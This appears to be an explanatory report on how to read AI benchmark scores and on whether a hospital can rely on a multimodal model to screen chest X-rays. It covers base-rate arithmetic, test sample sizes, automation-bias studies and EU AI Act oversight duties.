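The report meets criteria worth four-sevenths of the total weight and scores 57%, but it misses the faulty door, the one fact that mattered. If the model had instead found the door but failed to cite the drawings, it would have scored 86%, and someone could have added the citations in a few minutes.

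An average of 57% could mean that every file met 57% of its criteria and none met them all, or that 57% of the files met every criterion and the rest met none. The first is probably closer to the truth, because a file with dozens of criteria, like a long chain of steps, has many chances to go wrong.

The score may also understate how good the files are. It leaves out the basic criteria, which models should usually meet, and some of the failures may be easy to fix. Artificial Analysis' launch article gives no score for human professionals, so it is unclear how a good employee would score.

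OpenAI's *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, contains 750 expert-written tasks from life-science research. According to LabCritics' *LifeSciBench*, each task has about 25 criteria, but the headline figure is the share of whole tasks passed, which was 36.1% for the best model reported, GPT-Rosalind. These scores cannot be compared with the previous benchmark's because the tasks differ. For someone who needs finished work, though, the share of tasks passed is the more informative measure.

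### What the results by industry cover

No model led in all ten industries. Fable 5.2 was first or tied for first in five, including engineering and finance, while Gemini 4 Carbon led in healthcare and Claude Opus 5.5 in construction. Each industry has only 20 tasks on average, so a small lead in one industry could easily be due to chance. Scores also varied by file type, and no model scored above 52% when the result had to be a Word document or a text file.

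The groups closest to what intelligence, disaster and legal analysts do are Logistics & Mapping, where Fable 5.2 led, and Law & Government, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 narrowly led. The published description does not mention satellite images or photographic evidence, and neither VIALS nor ConVBench is designed to test them. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a model could assess flood damage from the air. An aerial picture may cover a whole town, with each roof only a few pixels wide, so shrinking the picture could remove the detail an analyst needs.

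### The grader and the benchmark's author

GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, grades the finished files. AI graders can be very accurate on simple tasks. In the original VIALS study, GPT-5-mini only had to compare a short answer with the right one, and it agreed with human experts on 99.9% of 4,685 responses. Luna's task is much harder. To check a marked-up floor plan, it may have to see whether a circle surrounds the right door, and if it misreads the plan, it can accept a wrong mark or reject a correct one. In Rahimiakbar's tests, Luna also followed misleading cues on some kinds of question.

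Luna was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own work. OpenAI's models did not take the top three places, which is evidence against a large bias in their favour, but a bias of a few points could still change the ranking. Experts could check how reliable Luna's grades are by regrading a random sample of files.

Google DeepMind created the benchmark and also develops the Gemini models tested on it. It could have favoured them unintentionally, for instance by choosing kinds of files that they handle well or by deciding which criteria count as hard. The tasks are private, which keeps other developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking them for unfair criteria or mistakes, as researchers were able to do with MMMU-Pro.

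A strong bias towards Gemini is less likely because Artificial Analysis ran the tests itself and a model from Anthropic, one of Google's main rivals, came first. The three-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Carbon is still too small to show which is better for a particular office. A firm could learn more by giving both models twenty of its own finished projects, several times each, and having the people who did the work mark the results.

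## Deciding whether to rely on a model in high-stakes analysis

Suppose a hospital wants to use a multimodal model to screen 10,000 chest X-rays for suspicious nodules, and about 2% of the X-rays show them. The model scores well on a medical benchmark, but four more things have to be true before the hospital can safely rely on it.

| What has to be true | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
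| The benchmark's questions resemble the task | Similar results on a random sample of the hospital's own X-rays |
| The score depends on the images | Answers that get much worse without the X-ray and change when someone swaps it |
| Errors are rare enough for the stakes | Error rates from enough local cases, compared with a limit set beforehand |
| People will notice the errors that remain | A trial in which staff review the model's output, including some known mistakes |

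The case for relying on a model in high-stakes analysis depends on several assumptions, and it fails if any of them is false. A benchmark score alone doesn't establish any of them. For example, a model could read X-rays well and still be dangerous if busy staff approve the few mistakes it makes.

### Whether the test resembles the work

The same model can score very differently on similar-sounding tests. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* cites one study in which ChatGPT-4o made the right diagnosis 19.9% of the time from images alone, and another in which it correctly answered 59% of 222 image-based questions from a national radiology exam. A hospital that relied on the exam result would expect about three times the accuracy the model had on the image-only test.

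Developers' own tests often don't show whether a model is reliable enough for high-stakes analysis. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined more than 50 models trained on biomedical data in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*. They found no robustness tests for 31.4% of the models, and results on data from outside sites for only 9.8%. A third had shown similar performance across several datasets, which is weak evidence of robustness because researchers seldom know how the datasets are related.

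Xian and colleagues suggest listing the conditions that matter for each task and testing the model on them. Their list for an assistant that drafts MRI reports includes images from the four largest scanner makers, cropped and low-resolution images, common scanning faults, requests with typos, and pictures that are not MRI scans. The assistant may decline when the image is too poor. A list for chest X-rays might add portable machines and patients with pacemakers.

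The test also has to use the model as staff will use it, with the same version, settings, instructions and image size. Some models will not do the task. *Can Vision-Enabled Large Language Models Interpret Selected Static Urologic Images?* tested four models available in May 2025 on 16 medical images. Gemini declined all 16 and Copilot declined four. The researchers call their results a snapshot because companies update these models often, so the hospital would also have to repeat its test after each update.

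### What a flag means when the finding is rare

Suppose the hospital's test shows that the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Sensitivity is the share of X-rays with a nodule that the model flags, and specificity is the share of X-rays without one that it leaves unflagged. On 10,000 X-rays, the model would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 180 | 20 | 200 |
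| No nodule | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are right, or about 16%. The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of all X-rays that show a nodule, is

share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

On a benchmark where half of the X-rays show a nodule, the same model's flags would be right 90% of the time. In the hospital, where only 2% of X-rays show a nodule, false alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 49 clear X-rays for every one with a nodule. For half of the flags to be right there, specificity would have to rise to about 98.2%.

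Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. This model classifies 90% of the X-rays correctly, but a model that never flagged anything would classify 98% correctly.

When the model doesn't flag an X-ray, the chance that it shows a nodule falls from 2% to about 0.2%. But 20 patients would still go home with a nodule that the model missed, and the hospital has to decide whether that is acceptable.

### How many local cases are enough

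If a model gets a share p of cases wrong, its chance of making no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that chance is about 5%. So a model that makes no errors on 300 representative cases could still have an error rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. For n cases without an error, this upper limit is about 3 ÷ n. One error in 300 cases raises it to about 1.6%.

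This calculation can make a model look safer than it is when the finding is rare. A random sample of 300 X-rays would include only about six with nodules, too few to estimate reliably how many nodules the model misses.

| Nodules in the test, all found | Highest miss rate still plausible | Random X-rays needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 300 |
| 29 | 10% | 1,450 |
| 59 | 5% | 2,950 |
| 299 | 1% | about 15,000 |

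The hospital can save work by using archived X-rays that show nodules. It would measure sensitivity on those and specificity on a sample of clear X-rays, then use the formula to calculate what share of flags would be right at 2% prevalence. If the model found 90 of 100 archived nodules, its sensitivity would probably lie between about 84% and 96%.

The archive will list an X-ray as clear if every radiologist missed the nodule in it, so the test may leave out the hardest cases and count the model as wrong when it finds such a nodule. Later scans or biopsies can correct some of these labels. The cases must also be new to the model, which rules out public collections that its developer may have used for training. If staff rewrite the instructions to fix errors on the test cases, they need fresh cases to measure the result.

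### Practical checks and their limits

Removing the image is a quick way to find out whether the model needs it. Suppose a hospital normally sends the model each X-ray with a doctor's note, such as "heavy smoker, coughing blood". If the hospital sends only the note, the model should reply that there is no X-ray, but models sometimes describe one anyway. A model that passes this check can still misread an X-ray when it has one.

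Swapping the image is a stronger check. Staff can attach a clear X-ray to the worrying note and an X-ray with a nodule to a reassuring one. If the model still flags cases according to the notes, it is not really screening the X-rays. Xian and colleagues suggest a related test, giving the model a chest X-ray and asking about a knee injury to see whether it points out the mismatch. As in the medical stress tests, a wrong answer after a swap may only mean that the new image was harder.

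Rephrasing a question can expose unstable answers. If a model answers yes both to "Does this X-ray show a nodule?" and to "Is this X-ray free of nodules?", a radiologist should look at the X-ray. But a model can also get both questions wrong, and rephrasing won't expose that error because the two answers agree.

Running the model several times helps only with errors that vary from run to run. If it misses the same 20 nodules every time, more runs won't find them. If it instead has a 90% chance of finding each nodule on each run, three runs will find almost every nodule at least once. But flagging an X-ray after any positive run would raise false alarms from 980 to about 2,660.

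A second model can catch mistakes that the first makes every time, if the two make different mistakes. Suppose both have 90% sensitivity and specificity and their errors are unrelated. The X-rays that at least one model flags would include 198 of the 200 nodules, along with 1,862 false alarms. Those that both flag would include 162 nodules and 98 false alarms. If the models make exactly the same errors, the second adds nothing. In tests of other visual questions, leading models have given the same wrong answers, so the hospital should count how many nodules both models miss in its own test.

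The hospital can also ask the model to draw a box around each nodule it reports. A box around a rib or an empty patch of lung quickly exposes a mistake. But the model won't draw boxes around the 20 nodules it missed, and a box may make a wrong claim more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm.

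Letting the model abstain is useful if it tends to abstain on cases it would otherwise get wrong. Suppose it answers "unsure" on 1,000 of 10,000 X-rays, which then go to a radiologist, and that it would have missed 20 nodules if it had to answer every time. If its abstentions were unrelated to its errors, the 1,000 X-rays would include only about two of those nodules. If they included 15, the radiologist could find most of them. The hospital can and should measure this, because models often express high confidence in wrong answers. It should also record how many X-rays the model declines, since a model that answers only the easy ones can look very accurate.

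### Whether reviewers notice wrong advice

A common safeguard is to have a person check the model's output, but people tend to rely too much on automated advice. This tendency, called automation bias, makes the check less effective than it sounds.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

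| Radiologists | Accuracy with a right suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect is too large to be due to chance, even for the very experienced group. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, cautions against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI system was simulated. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done with no suggestion.

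Experience gave more protection in two other studies. In one, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the software had wrongly marked a scan, inexperienced readers rated it "unremarkable" 23.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% when they read the same scans without the marks. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time both with and without the marks, though each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

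Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of breast images along with an estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their last two years did so in about 90% of cases whether the estimate was right or wrong. The residents did not interpret any images, so the study tests only their judgement about advice.

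Studies show both a benefit and a risk in relying on language models. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer written questions, first alone and then with an answer and citations from a language model. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

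When the physician was right and the model was wrong, physicians who judged that a source supported the model's answer gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases. Those who saw no support did so in only 2 of 25. The physicians judged the citations themselves, so some may have found the sources convincing because they already found the answer convincing. Still, the result suggests that it is risky to treat a citation, or a box drawn on an X-ray, as proof that the model is right.

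Those physicians had written down their own answers before seeing the model's, so this precaution does not prevent automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts also gave their own answers first when estimating whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they abandoned 38 correct judgements after wrong advice and fixed 29 wrong ones after correct advice. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

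Training doesn't prevent people from relying on wrong AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three cases. That group's diagnostic score was 14 points lower than the other group's after adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three altered cases, the drop on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

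Most of these experiments gave wrong advice far more often than a good system would. Evidence from ordinary clinics is scarcer and less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help and found no detectable difference, which suggests the doctors were not copying its assessments. The comparison does not show how the doctors would have responded if the chatbot had made a serious mistake.

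Dratsch's suggested remedies include showing users the probability of each output, teaching them how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America. A hospital can also measure the problem by including past X-rays paired with suggestions known to be wrong in a trial run and counting how many of those errors the reviewers catch.

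Reviewers who look only at flagged X-rays will see none of the 20 missed nodules. Checking a random sample of the unflagged X-rays would help them estimate the miss rate, but it would take a long time because 1,000 of those X-rays would contain only about two nodules.

### Comparing the model with the realistic alternative

Radiologists also miss nodules, so the model's errors should be judged against what would happen without it. Suppose a radiologist working alone has 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the hospital's X-rays, and makes errors unrelated to the model's.

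| Arrangement | X-rays the radiologist reads | Nodules found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 10,000 | 170 | 490 |
| Model alone | 0 | 180 | 980 |
| Radiologist reads only what the model flags | 1,160 | 153 | 49 |
| Both read everything, and either can raise the alarm | 10,000 | 197 | 1,421 |

The model alone finds ten more nodules than the radiologist but raises 490 more false alarms, or 49 for each extra nodule. That may be acceptable if a false alarm leads to a second look, but not if it leads to a biopsy. If the radiologist reads only the X-rays the model flags, there is 88% less reading and most false alarms are removed, but 17 fewer nodules are found than if the radiologist worked alone. If both read every X-ray, they find the most nodules but save no time.

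These figures assume that using the model doesn't change the radiologist's judgement, which the experiments on automation bias make doubtful. People can also err by rejecting good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped physicians diagnose written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 physicians, those with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

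According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found no advantage for teams of physicians and AI over AI alone. Adding a person therefore doesn't guarantee better answers. But many of the studies used written cases, in which someone had already examined the patient and described the findings. These studies are weak evidence for letting a model read X-rays without a radiologist, since models do worst at reading images.

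A fair comparison also needs people working under normal conditions. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read mammograms that contained far more cancers than usual. Without AI, they found more cancers than the original screening had, but they also raised more false alarms. A human baseline from such a test could therefore make ordinary screening look more sensitive than it is. When the radiologists used AI support, their average reading time fell from 21 seconds to 13 and their specificity rose by 28%, but their sensitivity fell by 7%, which a hospital would miss if it measured only reading time and false alarms.

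Sometimes, without a model, nobody would look at the images. After a flood, analysts may have time to examine only a small fraction of the aerial photographs. A model that ranks the photographs for review could be useful even with a miss rate that would be unacceptable in cancer screening, provided nobody treats an unopened photograph as evidence that a street is safe.

### What the rules require

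Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand have published joint guidance, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. It warns that automation bias can weaken human oversight, and that recent studies cast doubt on whether a person and an AI tool will catch each other's errors. It also warns of the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from a machine.

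The European Union's AI Act turns some of these concerns into legal duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that depends largely on a system's intended use. The rule on human oversight, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies mainly to the developer, who must supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent it. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd, the Act also requires two qualified people to confirm each match separately, with some exceptions for police and border control.

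The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Developers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use, but the rule sets no minimum. A developer who reported 90% sensitivity and specificity would meet the duty to state the accuracy, but the hospital would still have to work out for itself that only 16% of the flags would be right.

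Organizations that use a high-risk system have duties of their own under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must

- follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- make sure that any input data they control is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and alert the developer and the authorities if they have reason to think it poses a risk
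- keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Screening software sold as a medical device would normally come under the later date. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

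If a developer follows the standards, its system is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared, and the rest were still in development. A hospital that starts screening in 2027 will therefore have to decide for itself how many missed nodules it can accept. It should do so before it sees the test results.
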